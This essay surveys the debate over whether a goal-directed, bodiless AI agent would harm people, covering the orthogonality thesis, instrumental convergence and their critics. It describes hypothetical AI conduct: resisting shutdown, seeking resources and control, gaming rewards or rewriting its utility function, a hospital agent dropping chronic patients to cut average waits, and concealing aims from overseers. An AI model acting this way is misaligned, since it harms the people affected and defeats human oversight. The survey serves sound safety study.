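# Would a Purely Rational Machine Agent Threaten Human Quality of Life?

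## The question and the terms it uses

Since at least the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether a machine could endanger people just by pursuing a goal well. The simplest version of the question concerns a machine that lacks the traits that usually make humans dangerous. It has no body, anger, greed or fear of death. Someone has given it a goal, and it only works out the best means to that goal. The question is whether it would harm people or leave them alone.

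People hurt one another out of jealousy, hunger, pride and fear, so a machine without any of these seems to have no reason to hurt anyone. But it would also lack sympathy and shame, so it would have no reason to avoid hurting people who stood between it and its goal. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, attributes the danger to this indifference and compares it with the way people treat pigs. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, which doesn't require anyone to dislike pigs.

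### Agents, goals and expected utility

An *agent* is a system that chooses its actions based on the results it expects from them. A chess program that compares the positions its moves would lead to is an agent, but a thermostat that switches on the heating at a fixed temperature is not, because it predicts nothing.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For someone saving to buy a house, money is an instrumental goal. Survival is harder to classify, and much of the dispute depends on it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that humans usually seem to value their own survival for its own sake, but that an artificial agent could place no final value on survival and still have instrumental reasons to survive.

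Agents rarely know for certain what their actions will do. The standard way to compare uncertain actions is *expected utility*. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action, and added up:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

A hypothetical agent has one final goal, calculating digits of pi, and gets one point of utility per million digits. It can use its own computer, which will certainly produce 100 million digits, or rent a faster cluster of machines. The cluster has a 70% chance of producing 200 million digits and a 30% chance of breaking down after 20 million. Using its own computer scores 100. Renting scores 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 20 = 146 on average, so the agent rents. If the cluster's chance of success were below about 44%,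 the agent would use its own computer.

The agent's utility function counts only digits, so renting would still score 146 even if the cluster's cooling fans kept a whole street awake at night. The neighbours' sleep would matter to this agent only if it affected the digit count, for example because tired neighbours might cut the power cable.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the usual argument for thinking that a clever machine would choose in this way. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains that an agent whose choices do not fit the expected-utility pattern can lose resources and get nothing for them by its own standards. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning time and energy. Omohundro expects that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself will remove such flaws if doing so takes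 few resources. Bostrom is more reserved, noting that an agent loses little by keeping some of its inconsistencies if it expects nobody to exploit them or if it refuses to bet. Expected utility is therefore best treated as an idealisation that real systems may approach to different degrees.

A *purely instrumentally rational agent* reasons only about the best means to its goals and never about whether the goals are worth having. Some philosophers use "rational" in a richer sense, in which a fully rational being would also recognise which aims are good. A reader with that sense in mind will find the worry odd. Bostrom avoids this ambiguity by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

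Such an agent can behave predictably without feelings. In Bostrom's example, people have no urge to fill out tax returns, but they do it every year because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want. When writers on this subject speak of a machine's "drive" to protect itself, they mean, or should mean, that it would protect itself because failing to would interfere with its other goals, not because it feels an urge to.

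### Two meanings of "no body"

People who find a bodiless machine reassuring may have either of two quite different things in mind.

The machine may lack *a living body with needs*. An animal has to eat, keep warm and repair itself, or it dies. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that only a system that has to maintain itself in this precarious way could care about its survival. He imagines a robot whose skills fade if it doesn't use them and which can overheat if it does, so when asked to do a job, it might suggest doing it tomorrow. Today's language models have nothing comparable at stake, since a wrong answer does not destroy the model.

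Or the machine may lack *limbs*, meaning any physical equipment for acting on the world. This limits what the machine can do but does not determine what it would want to do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use the term "affordances" for the range of actions open to an agent. Their extreme example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot affect anything. Software is seldom so limited. Even a program on an isolated computer can influence the people who operate it, and an internet connection gives it many more options. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could now lead an organisation entirely remotely.

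Something can have either property without the other. A factory robot arm has a limb but no needs, while a locked-in patient has needs but no way to act on them. We therefore can't infer a machine's reach from its lack of hunger or fear, or infer whether it has a motive to empty a bank account from its ability to reach one. A *non-embodied agent*, the kind at issue here, is software with neither a living body nor a robot body of its own.

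### Quality of life

*Quality of life* means people's health, safety, material resources and control over their own affairs. Much of the literature is about human extinction, but a machine could make most people's lives worse without killing anyone.

Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines includes Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, in which machines follow a directive to serve people and guard them from harm. To carry it out, they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist, and people lose control over their own lives. Eden describes a similar risk from well-meaning machines that do not understand how much people value freedom, autonomy and self-expression. Such a machine might conclude that the best thing for humanity is a permanent supply of hallucinogenic drugs.

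Machines can also lower the quality of life without pursuing goals of their own. An employer may use them to replace workers, or an army may use them as weapons. These harms may well be larger in the near term, but they result from human decisions. The dispute over the purely rational agent concerns harm caused by the means the agent itself chooses to reach its goals.

### Where the dispute comes from

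The usual starting point is a remark attributed to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial-intelligence laboratory at MIT. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, he suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The attribution is second-hand, and the Alignment Forum's entry on the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes him only as "possibly" the source of the idea.

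In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned against letting any servant, human or program, choose the means to a goal, because the more methods the servant can use, the more ways it can misread the goal. He thought that if programs could make themselves steadily more powerful, the slightest accident of careless design would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours. He still found the catastrophic scenarios hard to take seriously, because he expected developers to test such systems thoroughly before using them.

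Omohundro (2008) turned the worry into a general argument. His example was a chess-playing robot that resists shutdown and gathers resources only to play chess, and he claimed that almost any goal would have similar effects. He expected his audiences to start asking how to design such systems safely. Omohundro (2016) recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that some listeners instead stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

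Four years after the chess robot, Bostrom split the argument into two claims that its defenders still use. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Neither claim refers to malice or any other emotion. Bostrom concluded that people cannot safely assume that a superintelligent machine would not interfere with them just because its only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi.

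The best-known reply is that machines have no drives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

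The two sides have not moved much closer since. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to do what people ask. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered in the same article that this argument is very old and rests on a mistaken view of how intelligence works.

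### The steps of the argument

Much of the quarrel becomes easier to follow once the argument for danger is laid out in steps. It needs five:

1. Goal: the machine has a final goal and acts on it.
2. Subgoals: that goal gives it reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources or control.
3. Reach: it can affect the world enough to act on those subgoals.
4. Conflict: some of what it does costs people things they need or value.
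5. No effective limit: neither the content of its goal nor anything people can do stops it in time.

The argument fails if any one step fails, but how much each step requires depends on the harm in question. To end the human species, an agent would need enormous reach, and every safeguard would have to fail. Draining a town's savings, or running its hospitals for some purpose other than health, would require much less reach and fewer failed safeguards. An objection that rules out extinction may therefore not rule out harm to quality of life.

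The goal step has drawn the most philosophical resistance. S. Abbas Raza held in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that only fully Darwinian evolution could give a machine purposes of its own, of the kind people have. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related possibility that a very intelligent system might have no aims and do nothing. Neither point clearly applies when a person supplies the goal, as in the original question.

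Mitchell denies the subgoal step. If someone asks you for a cup of coffee, she says, you do not set about accumulating the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop you. Di Paolo rejects the step because he thinks a system that truly cared about existing would care about that more fundamentally than about any task, so self-preservation could not arise as a mere by-product of a task. A defender of the argument can reply that the agent need not *care* in Di Paolo's sense, any more than the taxpayer does. Zador and LeCun belong here too, though less neatly. They accept that machines will have the goals people set, but deny that machines will have a built-in wish to survive. Bostrom never assumed such a wish, since he claims that survival would be useful to the machine.

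The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes assumptions about both goal and reach. In *We're told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science, he objects that people who fear robots treat intelligence as an "all-powerful, wish-granting potion" mixed with something like a will to power. If he is right, a machine could be extremely good at reasoning and still be unable to do much. Mitchell, though skeptical of the argument as a whole, accepts that machines could have considerable reach. She told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if they were only playing a role.

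Fewer writers deny the conflict step outright. The closest alternative is the hope that people and machines could strike a deal that suits both. Bengio and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt the deal would last. Deals between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, but a machine that became much more capable than the people it dealt with could be sure of winning.

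Writers disagree about whether people could keep such a machine under control. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse AI*, relays the argument that a machine that wants anything will face rewards and punishments, including punishments from us. He adds that AI has developed gradually enough to leave plenty of time for fail-safe systems. Zador and LeCun write that even in the worst case, the robots will remain under our command. Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, objects to the idea that people could always switch the machines off, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to have thought of the off switch.

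## Whether reasoning alone gives an agent goals

The argument for danger starts from a machine that already has a final goal. A purely rational machine would have to get its goal from reasoning. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that this is possible. His example is a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone. Arithmetic gives the merchant a total, but he wants it only because he has a debt to pay or goods to buy at market. People use reason to learn what causes what, but if they care about neither the cause nor the effect, knowing the connection does not motivate them to act.

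Hume concluded that reason cannot oppose a desire, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason supplies no impulses. Reason can only correct a desire that rests on a mistake, as when someone stops wanting a fruit after learning that it isn't delicious. Hume held that a desire involving no mistake about the facts or the means is not contrary to reason, even if someone prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

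Both sides of the dispute can draw on Hume's view. If he is right, a machine that could only reason would have no motive to harm anyone, or to do anything at all. But on his view, once someone gives the machine a goal, reasoning alone will never lead it to object, however trivial the goal is and however much pursuing it harms other people. The machine in the original question has a goal, so this second, less comforting implication matters more.

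Hume also argued that some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, cause so little agitation that people mistake them for reason. Someone who expects a calm, unemotional machine to be decent may therefore be crediting it with benevolence without noticing. The same mistake can lead someone to assume that a calm machine would naturally love its own life.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This resembles Hume's view but is narrower. It implies that a superintelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

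The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. Suppose, for example, that anyone who fully grasped that cruelty is wrong would feel some pull to avoid it. Bostrom points out that an agent might still have a stronger desire that overrides that pull, or might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the belief.

Bostrom's claim is about what is possible "in principle". He adds in a footnote that it does not follow that people could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked. It also doesn't follow that strange or harmful goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one about likelihood. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial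 Simulations* (2024) makes a similar point about the field's stock example, a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. The fact that someone could build such a machine is no reason to expect that anyone will. The criticism is fair, because the thesis implies that even a very clever machine isn't bound to be good, but doesn't establish how likely harm is.

Stuart Armstrong gives the fullest argument for the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent cannot stay highly efficient for long if its goal is to be much less efficient, and it cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other final goal.

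The easiest case is a machine that follows the expected-utility formula. Its utility function is a separate component, so an engineer could replace "digits of pi" with "paperclips" without changing how the machine predicts and plans. Many systems, including neural networks, have no such component. For these, Armstrong starts from human goals, which already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can presumably build one with any goal that some human has had. They could then use rewards to push that goal further in the same direction.

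For superintelligent machines, he imagines an "Oracle" that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. An engineer connects it to a less capable AI with some goal G. The less capable AI queries the Oracle about each available action and picks the one that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis therefore has to say that nobody could build an Oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

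This is a strong argument against the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds must end up with the same morality, but it is much less informative about the machines companies will build. Armstrong accepts that developers will aim at a narrow range of goals, and he thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) draw the same lesson in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. The warning may still be necessary, since Myers and Everett detect an unspoken assumption, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, that improving a machine's performance also improves its morals.

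### Would a rational agent question its ends?

Many philosophers think that rationality includes more than Hume allowed. In *Human-centered AI*, Sparks and Wright (2023) contrast the economist's picture of a rational person with Aristotle's. The economist considers people rational if their preferences are consistent and they take suitable means to their ends, while Aristotle thinks reasoning well also involves having ends worth pursuing. Their example is Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money and neglects everything else, including his relationships. The economist would find no fault with him because his choices fit his preferences perfectly, but an Aristotelian would say that he has the wrong end because it is ruining his life.

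The same two philosophers, Wright and Sparks (2023), applied this idea to machines in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, a paper for a computer ethics conference. They argue that nobody will solve the problem of keeping machines in line with moral values as long as machine rationality means only efficiency in reaching given ends. They want machines that can also judge which ends are good. In their view, a machine that takes sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent. They do not claim that machines could have the freedom Kant thought morality required.

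This may be good advice to engineers, but it does little to show that a purely instrumental agent would be safe. If engineers must change their methods to build machines that assess their own ends, then machines that don't assess them are possible, and the usual methods aim to build those. Refusing to call such a machine intelligent would not make it less capable. Bostrom makes this point with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning his life around this preference.

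A bolder view is that a sufficiently rational agent would have to become moral, whatever its designers did. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute to Kant the view that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Armstrong mentions a related, more recent argument by Alan Gewirth that any agent contradicts itself unless it respects other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

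The version most discussed in the debate about AI combines three claims: moral truths exist whatever anyone thinks about them, a superintelligent agent would be able to discover them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Philosophers call the third claim *moral internalism*. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. The argument needs all three claims, however, and Dung notes that people who believe in objective moral truths are probably more likely than others to reject internalism.

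Dung grants all three claims for the sake of argument and still thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. He asks readers to consider a person who writes excellent ethics papers and gives good moral advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but say they are only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. An internalist could likewise say that a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

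This seems right as long as internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Someone could instead make the empirical claim that minds that become very good at understanding the world tend to start caring about others in the process. Dung discusses some evidence for this from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to evidence in connected ways. If the same were true of machines, an amoral superintelligence would be possible but unusual.

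*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence and values develop together. But a machine trained to win at Go has no such needs. Even when intelligence and values develop together, the values need not be kind to others, as a cat's are not kind to mice.

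### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon instead object that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent machine would escape human control is about *general intelligence*, meaning abilities that exceed those of humans in virtually every domain. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense. But if the claims concern different things, they don't together imply that superintelligent machines threaten human survival.

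Müller and Cannon dispute the view that enough instrumental intelligence would be dangerous by itself. They argue that a chess program has no information about anything outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to infer that playing chess takes electricity, that people control the supply, and that there are ways to win other than by playing well. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would have to think like the general. They ask why a machine that can rethink its problem in this way would never examine its own goal.

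Müller and Cannon illustrate the question with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but they apparently do not expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to draw a line between these two thoughts.

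The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider both thoughts but would accept only one of them. An agent can consider an idea without being persuaded by it, and greater intelligence makes it less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine takes "better" to mean "more wins at Go", it will examine the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal, and conclude that the claim is false. If people instead define "better" in terms of suffering, the machine would agree that killing everyone is worse but carry on anyway, because its goal has nothing to do with suffering.

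Häggström applies the same reasoning to goals themselves. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to switch its goal to preserving ecosystems can compare the two goals only by the standard of its present one. It therefore chooses whichever would lead to more paperclips, which is usually keeping its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser takes up ecosystem preservation, and offers a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

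People seem to revise their deepest aims, and Müller and Cannon rely heavily on this. Häggström suspects that people change their aims because they have no clear view of their final goals, so the flexibility may be a sign of confusion rather than insight. Dung suggests that the human equivalents of a final goal are basic drives such as hunger, which people do not reason themselves out of. This is not entirely convincing, since hunger strikers override that drive for a cause.

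Häggström's reply works for the agent in the original question, which by definition reasons only about means, but real machines might not be like that. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as maximising paperclips. If objective moral truths exist and necessarily motivate anyone clever enough to find them, a sufficiently intelligent agent would not keep such a goal. He doubts this but thinks it deserves some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also warns that objective morality might not favour people. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a moral machine would have reason to replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

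Who is right in this exchange matters much less for quality of life than for human survival. Müller and Cannon argue against the claim that superintelligence threatens human existence, but they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### An agent that rewrites its own goal

Another argument for safety turns the machine's abilities on its own utility function. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, starts with a sliding-block puzzle, a 3 × 3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The agent's utility depends on whether the tiles are in order and on *n*, the number of steps taken so far:

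u(S) = 100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n otherwise

From a position two moves away from the solution, the agent can get 98 points at most. Menezes then adds the option to rewrite its utility function so that every position is worth infinity. No other option can score higher, so the agent rewrites the function and never moves the tiles again. Menezes argues that every superintelligence humans design would eventually do this. People could try to lock the utility function, but a superintelligence would by definition find a way past any lock they could think of.

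Whether the agent should rewrite its utility function depends on which function scores the rewrite, and when the agent is choosing, it still has the old one. If rewriting takes one step and leaves the tiles out of order, the old function gives it −1, compared with 98 for solving the puzzle. The agent would prefer rewriting only if it cared about the score it will read afterwards rather than about the tiles. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) make the general point in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, using a machine that considers switching from paperclips to thumbtacks and needs a criterion for deciding which goal is best.

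Some machines might still behave as Menezes predicts. If training produced a machine that pursued its reward signal for its own sake, tampering with the signal could be its best option. So his argument may apply to machines of this kind, but not to every designed superintelligence.

Even if a machine did eventually fall idle, it could do a great deal of harm first. Menezes accepts that the usual dangers remain while a machine is smarter than people but cannot yet break the lock on its utility function. A better lock widens this dangerous range of intelligence and makes the machine more likely to set off an evolutionary process before it breaks the lock. Menezes expects the products of such a process to put their own persistence before everything else.

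### How machines come to have goals in practice

Engineers give a machine its goals rather than leaving it to reason its way to them, and some people find this reassuring. Bruiger (2021) argues in a self-published essay, *The Value Alignment Problem*, that a machine has no goals except those of its programmers unless it maintains itself as a living thing does. If someone ordered the chess computer Deep Blue to improve its game by taking over the internet, he says, the catastrophe would result from an insane human decision. But he allows that the situation gets "tricky" when nobody knows what the program is, as with a neural network. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, so his exception covers most of the cases that worry people.

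The simplest way to give a machine a goal is to tell it what to do. Sparks and Wright quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. It is hard to state a purpose that anticipates everything that could go wrong. Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI agent to reduce the average waiting time for appointments. The agent finds that people with chronic illnesses need many appointments that are hard to schedule, so it stops offering them. The average wait falls, as the manager asked, but the sickest patients are worse off.

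*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a superintelligent machine would be unlikely to interpret instructions so crudely. Its author asked a language model what a superintelligent computer would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This is a good reply to stories in which a brilliant machine fails to grasp what people mean, but it shows only what the model says in a conversation. Dung's amoral ethicist would give the same answer, so the answer alone cannot show what a system will pursue when it acts.

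Training largely determines what a system pursues. In *reinforcement learning*, developers write a reward function that scores the results of a system's actions. The system tries many actions, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers also use this method on language models, which first learn to predict text and then receive rewards based on human feedback. Dung sees this as practical support for the orthogonality thesis, since developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Systems that play video games often find ways to earn points without playing as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely.

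He cautions that developers may not be able to produce broad real-world ability with just any reward function, in which case ability would limit which goals an agent could have. Some philosophers also doubt that a system trained only to imitate examples has goals at all.

A machine can also acquire the wrong goal when its reward function is right. Dung treats the reward function as if it determined the system's final goal, but training only reinforces whatever behaviour earned rewards in the situations that came up. Suppose that a game rewards an agent for opening chests, and that it needs a key for each one. If keys are scarce during training, an agent that wants keys for their own sake will score just as well as one that wants to open chests, because collecting every key always helps. Developers could tell the two apart only in a level with many keys and few chests, where the first would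 keep collecting keys it couldn't use. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, rejected the strategy of collecting surplus keys as inefficient when it was suggested. GPT-4o could evidently recognise the point of the game from a description, but that doesn't tell us what goal an agent would learn by playing it.

"The goals we set" can mean the words someone typed, the reward function a developer wrote, or the behaviour that training happened to reinforce. Any of these can differ from what people meant. Armstrong notes that programmers often install a goal exactly and only later realise that it wasn't the one they wanted. To avoid this, Russell proposes a machine that stays unsure of its objective and keeps consulting people about it.

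Developers could in principle look for the mismatch before they release a system, but this is difficult. The key collector and the chest opener behave identically throughout training, so good training results don't show which one the developers have. Asking the system may not help either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly serve its goals by telling them so.

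## How far human motives are a guide to a machine's

Until recently, natural selection had produced every goal-directed agent that people knew. Skeptics think this misleads people into assuming that a clever machine will cling to its existence and push others aside, as clever animals do. In an essay for the website Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares this to looking into a mirror and mistaking your reflection for the machine's future. If he is right, the subgoal step of the argument for danger persuades people because of human psychology, not because of anything about machines.

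### Evolution, dominance and survival

Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American that intelligence, like horns, claws or flight, can help an animal survive but doesn't create an urge to rule over others. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting. Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

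Pinker makes a similar point in a passage that Boudry quotes. He argues that no law requires intelligent agents to become "ruthless conquistadors", and gives women as an example of a highly intelligent form of life that evolved without this defect. But Boudry admits in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and resist anyone who tries to change their goals.

That footnote is a large concession. The argument for danger requires only a machine that keeps itself running and holds on to its goal, not one that enjoys ruling. Intelligent animals vary widely in how much they seek dominance, but they nearly all protect themselves. Zador and LeCun can explain this by natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest organisms. But if every animal has the instinct, we can't learn from animals whether an intelligent planner without it would protect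 itself anyway.

Even in animals, natural selection favours survival only as a means. A honeybee dies when it stings a person, and parents sometimes risk their lives for their young. Boudry explains that selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, and staying alive usually does. Bostrom likewise treats a machine's survival as a means. But an animal has a built-in urge to survive, while a machine would have to work out that survival is useful.

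Boudry doubts that machines have the kind of goal that would lead them to this conclusion. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* separates two things that people call "goals". An evolved creature has a sense of self and a bundle of drives that it brings to every situation, while a digital system has a narrow target that applies in a particular context. A chess program aims at checkmate, but none resists being switched off just before it delivers mate. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* adds that engineers have been making chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control.

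A chess program has no information about anything outside the board, as Müller and Cannon pointed out, so it may fail to protect itself only because it can't foresee a shutdown. This explanation fits its behaviour as well as the view that systems without evolved drives never protect themselves. We could find out which is right only by studying a system that understands its own circumstances. In the academic version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich call this understanding "situational awareness". They note that many people expect developers to build systems that have it, because such systems would be much more powerful.

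### Whether wanting requires feeling

The philosopher Margaret Boden thought machines were harmless because they have no needs. Her essay *Robot says*, adapted from a lecture she gave at Cambridge in 2018, claims that computers can't have needs, cravings or desires, so nothing matters to them. People often asked her whether robots would take over society, and she answered that "they certainly won't want to" (Currier, 2025, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*). She also described a computer's goals as "empty of feeling".

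Boden compares such machines to John Marcher, the central character in Henry James's *The Beast in the Jungle*. Marcher is helpful and considerate to his companion May Bartram for years, but near the end the reader learns that she never really mattered to him. The comparison is less reassuring than Boden intended. If Marcher's conduct could be steady and organised without his caring about her, a machine could also do harm without caring. *Meh bots* (2018), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, agrees that no current computer has real human motivation, but objects that Boden doesn't explain why computers could never have it, or deal properly with the possibility that robots take over without it.

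Slate's *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (2016) argues that people are safe whether or not a machine has feelings. A machine without feelings can't want anything, so it has no reason to act against people or to overcome their resistance. The essay's example is AlphaGo, which had recently beaten a Go champion but took no pleasure in winning and couldn't decide that it would rather play chess. A machine with feelings will have to develop a moral sense, because people can punish it for behaving badly.

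AlphaGo is a strange example for the essay's claim that a dangerous machine would have to think of ways around people's resistance and want to carry them out. On the Go board, AlphaGo got around the resistance of one of the world's best players without wanting anything. It was harmless because it could only make Go moves, so giving it feelings would not have made it dangerous. A machine with more options might still be dangerous without feelings.

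The other half of the dilemma depends on the philosopher Peter Singer's account of moral progress. If I claim more nuts than you, you will ask why, and I have to give you a reason that you can question. Over time, this pushes a society towards fairer rules. Slate expects machines to go through the same process because they will have to bargain for goods in an economy that people dominate. This may be true of early machines. But I have to justify my extra nuts only if I need your cooperation, and a machine might eventually stop needing ours.

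Others who tie values to the body do not find this reassuring. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) describes feelings as an organism's way of representing what matters to its body. Pain, for example, makes an animal protect damaged tissue while it heals. He regards a machine as a tool, with only its makers' goals, unless it maintains itself as a living thing does. If it did, programmers could influence its values only in the limited way that parents influence their children's. He doubts that a machine could have all the abilities people hope for and still be a tool.

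### Whether intelligence can do without emotion

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) questions whether a purely rational machine could exist. She describes four fallacies in people's thinking about AI, one of which is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites neuroscience research suggesting that the brain structures for thought are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and language research suggesting that people understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors. She also argues that emotions and "irrational" biases, which people usually see as obstacles to reason, help make intelligence possible.

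Mitchell applies this to an example from Russell, in which a superintelligent climate-control system has to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. She objects that such stories assume a machine could be superintelligent yet lack basic common sense. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's thinking and objectives.

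Mitchell's evidence suggests that humans do not reason independently of their bodies, but it doesn't show that nothing else could. She herself lists how far the parts of human cognition can be separated as an open question. Since she wrote in mid-2021, developers have built language-model agents that write software and carry out long tasks without having a body. These agents are not examples of pure reason, because they learned from text written by people with bodies and emotions. But they show that a system can become competent at a wide range of work without ever being hungry or tired.

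Mitchell's view also conflicts with an argument other skeptics make. The attributes she thinks may be inseparable from human intelligence include desires and "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy". If they are inseparable, a machine with human-like intelligence would have them too, and might well object to people switching it off. Zador and LeCun find machines reassuring because they think intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, and Boudry agrees with them that intelligence is independent of goals. A skeptic therefore can't use Mitchell's argument to dismiss the purely rational machine and then use Zador and LeCun's to show that real machines will lack a survival instinct.

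### Breeding or natural selection

Zador and LeCun's reassurance depends on machines not having gone through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, believes that selection has already begun. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, including artificial ones. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. There are many different AI systems, some do better than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into new systems. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to compete by adopting the most effective agents they can get, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking.

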